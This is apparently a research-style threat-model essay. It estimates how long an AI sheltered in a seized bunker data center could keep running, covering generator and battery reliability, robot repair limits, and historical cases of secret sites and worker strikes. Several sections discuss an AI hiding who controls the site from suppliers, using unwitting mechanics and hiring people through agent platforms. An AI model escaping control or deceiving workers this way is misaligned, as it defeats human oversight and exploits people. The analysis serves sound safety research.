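The ordinary version has two diesels running together and enough fuel and cooling water for two weeks. The heavily stocked version has ten diesels used in turn and enough supplies for six months, with 1.5 million litres of fuel and 18,000 m³ of water. The version built to run without visits has solar panels with several inverters, two sets of batteries that can each carry the site through the night, radiators that use no water, and drainage that runs out through a hillside.

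| System | Ordinary | Heavily stocked | Built for no visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 14 days | 180 days | None needed |
| Engines or panels | 69 days | 368 days, with a β of 5% | Decades |
| Heat rejection | 14 days of water | 180 days of water | Probably years |
| Drainage, once the last pump stops | 4 days | 39 days, with an empty floor below | No limit while the drain is clear |
| Batteries | Only bridge gaps | Only bridge gaps | About 625 days |
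| Controls | About 4 years | About 4 years | About 6 years, with two separate sets |
| Computers | Years | Years | Years |
| **First to go** | **Fuel and water, at two weeks** | **Fuel and water, at six months** | **Batteries, at about 20 months** |

The times for engines, batteries and controls are averages, so any of this equipment could fail much earlier. The drainage row is based on an assumed inflow of one litre per second.

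At the ordinary site, supplies would usually run out before the machines broke. The two diesels have a 93 percent chance of lasting the two weeks. An AI that switched off half its computers could stretch the fuel to nearly a month, but by then the engines would be due for at least one oil change.

At the heavily stocked site, the engines would have more than enough running time, but six months is long enough for something else to go wrong. With a β of 5 percent, the diesels have about an 82 percent chance of powering the site for 180 days. The controls have an 88 percent chance of lasting that long and the cooling equipment 92 percent, assuming no spares are already connected. The chance that all of them last is

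0.82 × 0.88 × 0.92 ≈ 66 percent

so about one time in three the site would stop with fuel still in its tanks. Some control failures need only a reset, which an AI might manage by itself, and that would improve the odds a little.

With ten engines, the AI could also work around missed maintenance. It could stop each engine after 500 hours, when its oil change is due, and start the next, instead of running each one until it fails. The ten engines would then run for a total of 5,000 hours, or 208 days, on their original oil and filters. If the oil needed changing every 250 hours, they would run for only 104 days.

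A second source of power would help more than extra fuel. In *Resilience and economics of microgrids with PV, battery storage*, Marqusee, Becker and Ericson (2021) found that adding solar panels and batteries to diesel generators could make a site's own power more reliable and cheaper, and that the combination lost little performance even right after a hurricane. Their estimates are for maintained equipment and mainly for outages of up to two weeks.

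Solar power could run the site much longer than that. For systems with several central inverters, Marqusee and Stringer recommend using an MTTF of 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The batteries would probably fail much sooner. If each set has an MTTF of 10,000 hours, two sets last 15,000 hours on average, or 1.7 years, by the same arithmetic as two diesels. Published estimates for a single set vary so much that the average for two could be anywhere from seven months to ten years. If the inverters can work without batteries, the AI might still run by day after both sets fail. But people outside could disable the panels long before anything wore out.

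### Sites on the grid or a reactor

If the grid stays up, the reference site needs neither diesel nor the engines, and the rest of its plant would run for an average of 2.4 years before the first serious failure. But people outside run the power stations and lines and could cut the site off at a substation whenever they chose, so the time limit would depend more on their decision than on any machine. If they cut it off, the site would have to run on its own fuel and engines.

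A reactor on the site would end its dependence on fuel deliveries, but would need its own operators, pumps and safety systems. An AI sheltered there would have to replace those operators as well as the mechanics.

### How wrong could these numbers be?

The diesels' mean time to failure (MTTF) matters most. Marqusee and Stringer give a range of 800 to 2,400 hours for well-maintained machines. Ten diesels used in turn would therefore last between 333 and 1,000 days on average if they failed independently. Two diesels with a mechanic would last between 407 days and more than nine years on average. Their range is wider because the main term in their formula contains the square of the MTTF.

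Nobody maintains the machines at an empty site, so its true figure could be below the bottom of the range. An engine that ran for 1,100 hours without attention would miss two to four oil changes. The poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong averaged only 61 hours between failures, and at that rate ten used in turn would last 25 days. But those generators had been neglected for years, while the bunker's engines would start in good condition. The true figure for the first few months is probably well above Hong Kong's, but existing records don't show by how much.

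The β of an abandoned site is equally uncertain. So is the share of faults that an AI could clear by resetting a controller, opening a different valve or starting another machine.

A trial could measure most of this. Its organizers would service a site's diesels, connect a steady load, lock the doors and let operators or an AI control the plant only remotely. They would log when each machine failed, why it failed, whether a remote reset fixed it and whether the next machine started. Sensors could track the oil, the filters and the engine-room temperature. Comparing the results with those from an identical site with a crew would show how much difference maintenance made, if the crew also recorded the faults it caught before they stopped a machine.

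Five such sites, each running one engine at a time for six months, would accumulate 21,600 engine-hours. At the recommended MTTF, that would produce about 20 failures, enough to place the true MTTF between about a third below the measured value and two-thirds above it. If the engines lasted only a few hundred hours without care, the organizers would know within weeks, as long as they had locked enough spare engines inside.

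Measuring β, the share of failures that have a common cause, would take much longer. If β were 5 percent, 20 failures would include one common-cause failure on average, with a 36 percent chance of including none. The organizers could learn more by deliberately introducing shared faults, such as water in the fuel or a wrong setting in every controller, and recording which ones the operators worked around from outside.

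## Which repairs can robots do today?

The estimates for an empty site assume that nothing inside it can replace a filter or tighten a bolt. Robots could change that, but they are much better at some jobs than others. They already patrol buildings and carry heavy loads, and companies are testing them on small repairs to servers and network equipment. They still struggle with cables, and there is little public evidence of robots fixing leaks or overhauling engines.

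### Inspecting and carrying

Inspection is the easiest job because the robot doesn't have to touch anything. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model lets robots read complex gauges and sight glasses, the small windows that show how much liquid is in a machine. The company found this use while working with Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robots patrol factories. Data centers also use robots to patrol, monitor conditions and help technicians remotely, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026).

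A patrol robot without arms would still be useful to a sheltered AI. It might spot oil leaking near a hot exhaust, which is how the 1976 fire at Cheyenne Mountain began. The AI could then stop that engine and start another, but the robot couldn't repair the leak, so the stopped engine would stay out of service.

Robots can also carry heavy loads across a flat floor. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes motorized carts, shown by Meta in 2023, that can move loaded server racks weighing up to 1,500 kg. Meta now uses robots at several sites to move racks and track inventory. They have trouble with corners and cables on the floor. An old bunker with steps, raised door sills and narrow passages would be even harder for them to navigate.

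### Small repairs in the server room

Meta has since tested robots on repairs, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. Two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been practising cabling at the company's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. A robotic arm from Kinova switches servers off and on again. In New Albany, Ohio, robots from ABB reseat components, pulling them out and pushing them back in to restore a poor connection. Techstrong IT describes the ABB machines as four-wheeled robots with six-axis arms.

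The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cabling robot could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need, and a large AI would probably run on computers of that kind. Helen Oleynikova, who heads the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

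In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, Microsoft researchers Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024) propose data centers whose software schedules repairs and sends robots to do them. They describe four stages of automation above fully manual work.

| Level | Who does the repairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians, by hand |
| 1 | Technicians, using automated devices |
| 2 | Robots do specialized tasks while people supervise or steer them |
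| 3 | Robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision |
| 4 | Robots do every repair without supervision |

A sheltered AI without a crew would need Level 4, or at least Level 3 with the AI as supervisor. In 2024 the Microsoft team was working mainly on Levels 1 and 2, and it expected a fully self-maintaining data center to take many years.

The team started with optical transceivers, the plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables. When a network link fails, technicians first unplug the transceiver and plug it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber. If that doesn't help, they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

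Microsoft built one robot to reseat transceivers and another to clean them. The first pushes its slim gripper between the cables and pulls the transceiver out by its tab. The second detaches the fiber, photographs its end, cleans the fiber and transceiver, and reconnects them. The whole operation takes a few minutes, and inspecting a cable with eight fibers takes under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If the robot can't get a part clean, it signals for human help. The team had not yet tried using robots to lay new fiber.

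Repairs can also cause new faults, because moving one cable can disturb the cables beside it. Hong and colleagues suggest that the software should move traffic off the neighbouring links before the robot reaches in. An AI that controlled both the network and the robots could do this easily.

Microsoft's *CRAFT* shows progress since then. A robot has removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 computers. In another demonstration, one arm parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm plugs in a transceiver. Microsoft calls the success rate for connectors high but gives no number. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets out a broader goal of having robots handle hardware from a rack's first assembly to its removal.

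### Cables in a tangle

Cables are hard for robots because they bend, hide one another and move when touched. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on the routine data center job of unplugging a fiber connector, brushing it on a cleaning pad and plugging it back in. The best version scored 76 percent in 48 trials.

That score is the average of the success rates for grasping the connector and for plugging it back in, so it overstates how often the robot finished the job. The five versions with depth information, including the best one, grasped the connector in 88 to 98 percent of trials. The best version's success rate for the whole job must therefore have been between 54 and 65 percent.

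The robot also had the easiest possible setting, with every other port empty. It still failed when the researchers removed a red plastic block from the background, because the block had been there during training. Tying up a loose cable on the robot's arm also made it fail. The researchers got around these problems by cropping the camera images and fixing how the cable hung. In a bunker, smoke stains or a failed lamp could change the scene far more than a missing block.

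Other cable jobs give similar results. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that a machine assembled 67 of 80 ribbon cables, or 84 percent. In separate tests of each phase, it lined the cable up correctly in 43 of 50 attempts and inserted an already aligned cable in 49 of 50. Most failures therefore came from handling the limp cable rather than inserting it.

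Before replacing a cable, a robot may have to find out where it goes. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method for following several cables of the same colour through a tangle, partly by having the robot move things aside. In 110 real tangles, the method did better than earlier tracing software and two general-purpose AI products, ChatGPT 5.2 and Nano Banana Pro. Newer general models may have narrowed the gap. A sheltered AI could avoid much of this work if the site's owners had labelled both ends of every cable.

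### Oil, leaks and engines

A bunker that generates its own power would need robots that can maintain generators as well as repair servers. A single diesel generator running all year would need 17 to 35 oil changes and would break down about eight times.

*Maintenance automation* (2025) tested a task close to the first of these jobs. In one of its experiments, a robot had to unscrew a cover, exchange a lubricant and put the cover back. A trial counted as a success only if no human operator had to help. Each experiment had five trials, too few to show much about reliability. A robot that succeeds 55 percent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding five times in a row.

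Robots can seal some leaks, but most of these robots are made for one kind of pipe. CISBOT, for example, travels inside cast-iron gas mains and injects sealant into the joints. A crew has to dig down to the main to put it in, and an operator controls it from the surface. A bunker has water, oil, fuel and coolant pipes of many sizes, and a leak might need a new gasket, a clamp or a weld.

To overhaul an engine, a robot would have to lift heavy parts, free seized bolts, measure wear and fit new parts to within fractions of a millimetre. In a test designed by He and colleagues, a robot has to assemble a small gearbox and tighten its bolts, but they have not yet reported any results. Cheyenne Mountain had its own skilled mechanics but still hired a specialist company to overhaul two generators. Meta has started programs to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year, so it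 evidently doesn't expect robots to take over those trades soon.

Norway's offshore oil industry has found another way to cut the need for visits, which is to keep the processing machinery on a crewed platform. Oseberg H, a platform that Equinor opened in 2018, holds little besides the wells and has no living quarters. Operators control it from a crewed platform nearby, and a pipeline carries the oil there for processing, where maintainers are close to the machinery. Equinor planned for only one or two maintenance visits to Oseberg H a year.

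The version of the reference site built to run without visits follows the same approach. Leaving out machinery would probably reduce repair work more than better robots would. But a sheltered AI that took over an existing site would have to use the machinery already there.

### What 96 percent success leaves undone

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a robot control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable robot control model. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and arranged them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long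 the trial lasted or how fast they worked.

Results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid 93 percent of the time, took a mug off a hook and put it on a table 75 percent of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time. The previous model succeeded 29 percent of the time with the mug and never with the lid or the rubbish.

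Even 96 percent would not be good enough for an unattended site. Turyshev's plan for a 1 MW data center in orbit includes about 400 repairs and planned replacements a year. With 96 percent success, the number left unfinished would be

400 × 0.04 = 16

a year. One failure in a thousand would leave 0.4, or two every five years. The table also shows the result for a site that skipped the planned replacements and did only the 70 or so unplanned repairs.

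| Jobs completed | Unfinished out of 400 | Unfinished out of 70 | Chance of finishing all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 16 | 2.8 | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 4 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 0.07 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 0.007 | 96% |

Turyshev's target for a first 1 MW site is at most one failure per thousand jobs, counting only jobs that still need outside help after the robot has tried again, changed tools and handed over to another robot. A first-attempt success rate of 96 percent could therefore be less of a problem than it looks. If the second attempt also had a 4 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both attempts would fail only 0.16 percent of the time, leaving 0.64 unfinished jobs a year.

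Many failures have a cause that a retry doesn't remove, though. If a bolt has rusted solid, the second attempt will probably fail too. A clumsy attempt can also make the job harder by bending a connector or dropping a screw into a machine. In Turyshev's procedure for swapping a computer cartridge, the robot grips the cartridge before releasing its connections, so the cartridge is still held and electrically safe if a later step fails.

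That procedure has ten steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot completes the whole job about 90 percent of the time. To complete 999 jobs out of 1,000, it would need to get each step right 99.99 percent of the time.

Robots can be very reliable at tasks they have practised. RL-100, a system that learned from human demonstrations and then by trial and error on real robots, completed all 1,000 of its test runs across eight tasks, which is good evidence that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time on those tasks. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 successes in a row. A robot can easily practise a task like squeezing oranges that often, but a bunker may need a new cooling pump only once in several years.

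### Who repairs the robots?

Robots also need people to maintain them. Meta's workers report losing time while robots recharge, and they have to move some robots between buildings by hand. Hong and colleagues want to keep today's data center technicians from simply becoming robot technicians.

The workload alone would not wear robots out quickly. Turyshev estimates 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year for each megawatt, while one robot could work about 3,500 hours a year. TBPN Digest's *Jacob Rintamaki on how robotics and AI are transforming data center maintenance* (2026), a summary of an interview, puts the life of an industrial robot arm at 30,000 hours, which would last about 43 years at 700 hours a year. But grease, seals, batteries and electronics age even when a robot is idle, and a mobile robot with hands has more parts that can break than an arm bolted to the floor.

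One robot could handle the workload, but Turyshev recommends at least three or four so that a single breakdown does not stop all maintenance. The plan assumes 12 major robot units, such as complete sets of joints, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a year. That is an average of 1.2 failures a year, each of which would take another robot 8 to 20 hours to repair.

If the site has no spare parts for its robots, their number shrinks. Suppose the 12 units make up four robots, and a robot stops when any one of its three units fails. The site needs at least two working robots, because a robot usually can't repair itself. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that at least two still work is 94 percent after one year, 54 percent after three years and 22 percent after five.

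The AI could do better by taking working joints from failed robots, if the robots shared a design. But a shared software fault or a broken charging station could stop all four robots at once.

Turyshev's plan includes several ways to deal with a broken robot. Other robots can pull it out of the way using rails and winches, fixed arms repair mobile robots, and each service area has a complete spare robot. If these fail, a visiting spacecraft replaces the whole set, and people come as a last resort. A sheltered AI could have all of these except the last two, which need outside help.

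### Which limits would a smarter AI remove?

Some of these failures come from poor understanding of the scene or the task, and better AI could fix them. The robot that failed when a red block disappeared had a suitable arm, but its control software had learned to rely on the wrong details. The software learned each phase of the job from about 100 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. Without people, an AI would have to steer the arm itself or let the robot learn by practice.

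Language models are already learning to control robots. Artificial Analysis tested them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). But a simulated robot never wears out, and its failed attempts don't break anything the site needs.

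Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. A sheltered AI might therefore know how to replace a pump but still depend on control software that others had trained for its particular robots. That obstacle may not last long. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the model DeepMind released before 2.5, could adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

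Hands are a harder problem. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model, using a many-fingered hand, unscrewed a light bulb 92 percent of the time but screwed one in only 36 percent of the time. Repairs need both skills, and a robot that can take a machine apart but not put it back together would do more harm than good. Hong and colleagues doubt that human-like hands suit most data center work, because even people struggle to get their fingers between the cables. They prefer small robots with grippers made for particular jobs, but those robots would be of little use in the generator room.

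Turyshev considers some repairs speculative even with good robots, including routing loose cables and recovering from severe structural damage without human control. For unfamiliar mechanical work, the plan is for a person to steer the robot remotely. A capable AI might take that person's place, since it could study the fault, compare it with the manuals and plan a repair. It would still need the right tools and a robot that could reach the damage.

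| Job | How a smarter AI would help | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an oil leak | Recognize it sooner | A camera with a clear view |
| Replacing a cable | Follow it through the tangle | A slim gripper and a spare cable |
| Changing engine oil | Choose the best time | Fresh oil, filters and tools that fit |
| Replacing a pump | Plan the lift and check for leaks | A strong enough robot and a spare pump |
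| Overhauling an engine | Diagnose wear and plan the work | Lifting gear, precision tools and many parts |
| Repairing a robot | Find the fault | A second working robot and spare joints |

An AI inside the site could improve its software without deliveries, but to improve its robots' motors and grippers that way, it would need a workshop, raw materials and machines that can make the parts. Workshops also need maintenance, and few bunkers are likely to have one that can make electric motors, bearings or computer chips.

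## Can people maintain a site without knowing what it is for?

A sheltered AI without capable robots would need people to do its repairs, but they might not have to know that they were working for it. When the US government ran a secret wartime site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, most of the workers did not know what they were making. The government also kept a secret bunker under the Greenbrier, a West Virginia hotel, but the maintenance crew there knew what the site was for and hid it from everyone else.

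### Watching dials at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, needed uranium with a high share of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Three plants at Oak Ridge raised that share in stages. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* describes the material passing from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12, so someone could work in one plant without learning what happened in the others.

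Y-12 had 1,152 machines called calutrons, according to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*. A calutron sent a beam of charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they landed in a separate collector. The operators sat for hours watching meters and adjusting knobs to keep the readings steady, which they could do without knowing what was in the beam. The Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018) reports that they did the job better than a group of scientists in a contest. The usual explanation is that the scientists stopped to work out why a reading had moved, while the operators just corrected it.

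The engineer Theodore Rockwell recalled in the Department of Energy's *Operating Oak Ridge's Calutrons* that 22,000 people worked at Y-12 at its peak. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* says about 10,000 young women operated the machines, but the US National Archives puts the number at "only a few thousand". The higher number may include everyone who ever held the job.

Their employer, the Tennessee Eastman Company, told them only that they were helping to win the war. One operator, Ruth Huddleston, told the Tennessee Encyclopedia that they weren't allowed to talk to anybody about the work. She learned its purpose the day after the bombing of Japan. She later said she was proud to have helped end the war, "but I kept thinking I had a part in killing those ..." Another operator, Gladys Owens, came back in 2004 still not knowing what her work had been, and asked the Y-12 historian,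 Ray Smith, to show her.

Workers saw trains bring in huge amounts of material, while almost nothing seemed to leave. This puzzled them, but they could infer little from it. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium, and couriers could carry the plant's product by hand. A data center's product is even harder to notice because it leaves through a cable.

Some jobs revealed more than others. Bill Wilcox, a chemist who joined in 1943, handled uranium. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* describes how staff had to call it "Tuballoy" or risk prison. Newspapers had written about possible uranium bombs before the United States entered the war, so a chemist would have learned a great deal from the real name. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, wanted people to know only what their jobs required. He and a small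 group of senior officers, scientists and company managers knew how all the sites fitted together.

A sheltered AI could watch dials and adjust settings itself, but it would need mechanics and electricians for repairs. They would have to understand the machines they repair, but they wouldn't need to know what the site is for. Contractors at commercial data centers routinely replace cooling pumps without knowing what the computers are doing.

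Oak Ridge had advantages that an AI would lack. Its workers trusted their employer's claim that the work mattered, the government could jail anyone who talked, and the secret had to last only from early 1944 until August 1945.

### The television crew at the Greenbrier

Between 1959 and 1962 the government built a bunker under a new wing of the Greenbrier hotel, where Congress could work during a nuclear war. In PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*, the man who became the bunker's director in 1970 says that 12 to 15 government employees looked after it. They posed as staff of Forsythe Associates, a company that serviced the hotel's audiovisual equipment. They spent 15 to 20 percent of their time actually doing that work and the rest on the bunker. Some hotel employees with security clearances helped with cleaning and mechanical jobs.

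The bunker had three 675 kW diesel generators, any one of which could power the site, and enough fuel for 40 to 45 days. The tanks held about 42,000 gallons (159,000 litres), which implies an average load of 550 to 610 kW, a little under half that of the reference site. An operator had to start each generator by hand. The crew was about the size estimated earlier for the reference site, ten people plus specialists, even though the Greenbrier's plant normally stood idle.

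The crew regularly replaced filters, medicines and food. They also kept a bed assigned to each of about 1,100 people and updated the list after every election. American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* reports that supplies usually came in the middle of the night. The crew ran the generators then too, because fewer people would notice the smoke. In winter drills, up to 50 hotel employees and perhaps 100 outside specialists sealed themselves in for 12 to 16 hours to test the equipment. Many more people had therefore been inside than the dozen or so who worked there.

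The neighbours were never entirely fooled, because they had watched trucks deliver vast amounts of concrete, huge steel doors and 110 urinals. Randy Wickline, who worked on the construction, said that "a fool would have known" it was a shelter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018). The hotel's historian, Robert Conte, noticed that the television crew were contractors, although the hotel employed its own electricians, plumbers and cooks.

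Most local people guessed that the bunker was for the president, which the hotel could truthfully deny. Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* attributes their silence to fear of the Soviet Union, pride, and worry about losing work at the area's biggest employer. One resident said everyone in town knew, but nobody talked about it because the hotel put food on the table.

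An anonymous tip brought Ted Gup, a reporter for *The Washington Post*, to the hotel in early 1992. His main sources came from inside the government's emergency planning and told him the bunker was obsolete. *The Washington Times* published the story first, on 29 May, and Gup's article followed two days later. The Speaker of the House quickly recommended that the government stop supporting the site.

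Nobody has publicly identified the tipster. Conte believes it was someone in the federal government who objected to spending money on the bunker after the Cold War. If so, the leak came from someone who knew about the site but did not help maintain it, and the people who did maintain it had kept the secret for 30 years.

### The chance that someone talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for the chance that at least one insider exposes a secret:

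L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

where t is the number of years, N is the number of insiders and p is the chance that any one of them reveals the secret in a given year. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains the middle part. If each insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, they all do so with probability (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from one gives the yearly rate of leaks. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in how he had handled groups that grow or shrink, but the formula for a constant number of insiders was right.

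Grimes estimated p, the chance per year that any one insider leaks, from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. He used the lowest of the three estimates, about four in a million from PRISM, to be generous to conspirators.

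His best-known example is the theory that NASA faked the moon landings. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had been in on it, the chance of a leak would have reached 95 percent in 3.7 years.

But many of them would not have needed to know about the hoax. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed it. With 300 insiders, the same formula takes about 2,400 years to reach 95 percent. Grimes accepts that only people who know the secret should count, but argues that other scientists would have uncovered a scientific fraud.

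The leak rate is just as uncertain, since the FBI case gives a value about 60 times as high as PRISM does. The table applies both rates to 30 years at the Greenbrier, first counting only a crew of 15 and then adding 150 people from the drills.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak at the PRISM rate | Chance of a leak at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 165 | 2% | 70% |

The long silence about the Greenbrier would be unsurprising given three of these four results and not very surprising given the fourth, so it is little help in choosing between them.

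Hagen's main objection is that Grimes's data come only from secrets that were exposed. Nobody can count the secrets that are still hidden, and if many are never exposed, the real leak rate is lower than these cases suggest. Grimes admits this possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. For instance, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders. If only 300 of them had known about PRISM, its leak rate would be about 100 times as high.

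Hagen also draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that the whistleblowers in these cases were not conspirators. Each worked in or for the organization, found out what was happening and objected. The formula leaves out leaks from people like this. If a sheltered AI had no human accomplices, N would be zero and the formula would always give a zero chance of a leak, even though a mechanic, or someone who never went near the site, could still find out.

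A secret can also be useful if it is temporary. An AI that needed one engine overhaul would only have to keep the mechanics from finding out what the site was for until they had finished.

### AI agents that hire people

AI agents can already pay people for physical work. RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for tasks that software can't do. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* lists deliveries, photography and attending events as examples. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

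By the middle of that month, more than 518,000 people had signed up for work, according to WIRED figures in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, and there were just over 11,000 job ads, or about one for every 47 people. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes two days on the site that earned its writer nothing. Some of the ads may have come from people rather than agents.

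RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, one of its investors, mentions a trial in which an AI manages a laundromat, which is closer to running a site than errands are. The company wants to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. A laundromat also has machines that break, but repairing a washing machine is much less urgent than repairing a bunker's last cooling pump.

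People who use RentAHuman expect to work for software. The platform shows that some people will accept an AI as an employer, but not that an AI could use a human name for months without being discovered. It is also weak evidence that an AI could find a diesel mechanic who can enter a secure site and return if the repair fails.

### Who could work out what was happening

The builders of the Greenbrier had to hide a bunker. If an AI took over a commercial data center in a bunker, the people who dealt with the site would already be familiar with the building, its fuel deliveries and its electricity bills. The AI would have to hide who was giving the orders, and a driver who had delivered diesel there for years might see nothing unusual.

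People in several other jobs would each see part of the operation. The figures below are for the reference site.

| Who | What they would see | What might make them suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel haulers | During a grid failure, a tanker load every three or four days | The site is still running after its owners said it had shut down |
| Parts suppliers and repair firms | Orders, and sometimes the machinery itself | Nobody from the site ever meets them |
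| Electricity company | A steady 1.3 MW, or about 11 million kWh a year | Usage doesn't fall when it should |
| Safety inspectors | Fuel tanks, fire systems and escape routes | No responsible person is present |
| Banks | Who pays, who receives the money and how much | The account holder can't explain the payments |

The owners and former staff would probably notice first, because they know who is supposed to be in charge. None of the others would see the whole operation unless somebody compared their records. Even years of payments can go unnoticed. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* cites a report in *The Washington Times* that the government paid the Greenbrier's owner $50,000 to $60,000 a year in rent for the bunker. Despite those payments, it took a tip for the story to come out.

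Workers' ignorance would therefore help an AI most before anyone knew it had taken over. A mechanic who thinks he is working for the usual owner has no reason to refuse. Once people outside knew which site the AI was in, they could warn the site's suppliers, banks and repair firms within hours. The AI would then need people who were willing to help it knowingly, or a way to force unwilling people to help.

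## When have the people who run vital plant been able to refuse?

Workers can refuse to work if they know whom they are working for. Power workers in Northern Ireland went on strike in 1974, and the regional government fell within two weeks. American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and lost their jobs, while most airline flights continued. Staff at two Ukrainian nuclear sites kept working in 2022 after an enemy army took over.

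### Northern Ireland, May 1974

At the start of 1974, Northern Ireland had a new government, the Executive. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power in it with nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The Sunningdale Agreement would also have given the Republic of Ireland a say in the region. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, called a strike for 15 May to oppose these plans. Power cuts began at 7 a.m. that day, and several large factories had closed by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

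The strikers left some of the power on. *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a press report from 20 May, says power workers had supplied about half of the region's electricity for three days and that only one of its five power stations was still operating. The Irish News reports that Ballylumford, a power station near Larne, avoided a total shutdown only because the strikers made a deal with the electricity service. Keeping some power on let the strikers pressure the government while still being able to threaten deeper cuts.

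Britain had thousands of troops in Northern Ireland and declared a state of emergency to use them to maintain essential services. Unconfirmed newspaper reports said the Army had flown in 300 specialist engineers from West Germany. On 27 May soldiers moved in to take over fuel supplies. *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), a history from the British socialist group Workers' Liberty, says the soldiers had technical problems at the refineries and at first moved less oil than the strikers' plan had allowed. Power workers at Larne then walked out and left Ballylumford power station to its technical staff.

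A soldier can learn to run a petrol pump in an hour, but a power station needs a crew who know how its particular boilers and turbines behave. A mistake there can cause damage that takes months to repair.

The grid made the replacement engineers' job harder still. As in a bunker, the sudden loss of one generator can overload the others and shut them down within seconds, and the risk is greater when few are running. Workers' Liberty says the strikers wanted the system run at levels low enough to risk this. Northern Ireland had no cable to Great Britain that could make up a shortfall, and a power station that has stopped usually needs electricity from elsewhere to restart. Replacement engineers could easily have caused the blackout they were meant to prevent, especially if the remaining technical staff had refused to help them.

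The Executive collapsed on 28 May, and London took over the region's government. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, lists the strikers' support in power generation, gas and petrol distribution as a key reason for their success. But he gives more weight to the alienation that many Protestants felt, and he calls the British response "shambolic". Armed loyalist groups also blocked roads and intimidated people who wanted to work. The power cuts alone might not have been enough.

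A second loyalist strike, in 1977, suggests that the power workers were necessary, though. Workers at the Ballylumford power station voted against joining it, the power stayed on, and the strike failed.

### The American air traffic controllers, 1981

On 3 August 1981 the US air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, went on strike over pay and working hours. American law forbids federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return and dismissed those who did not. *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the US transport safety agency, the NTSB, found that about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers (66 percent) had walked out. The system could still handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike.

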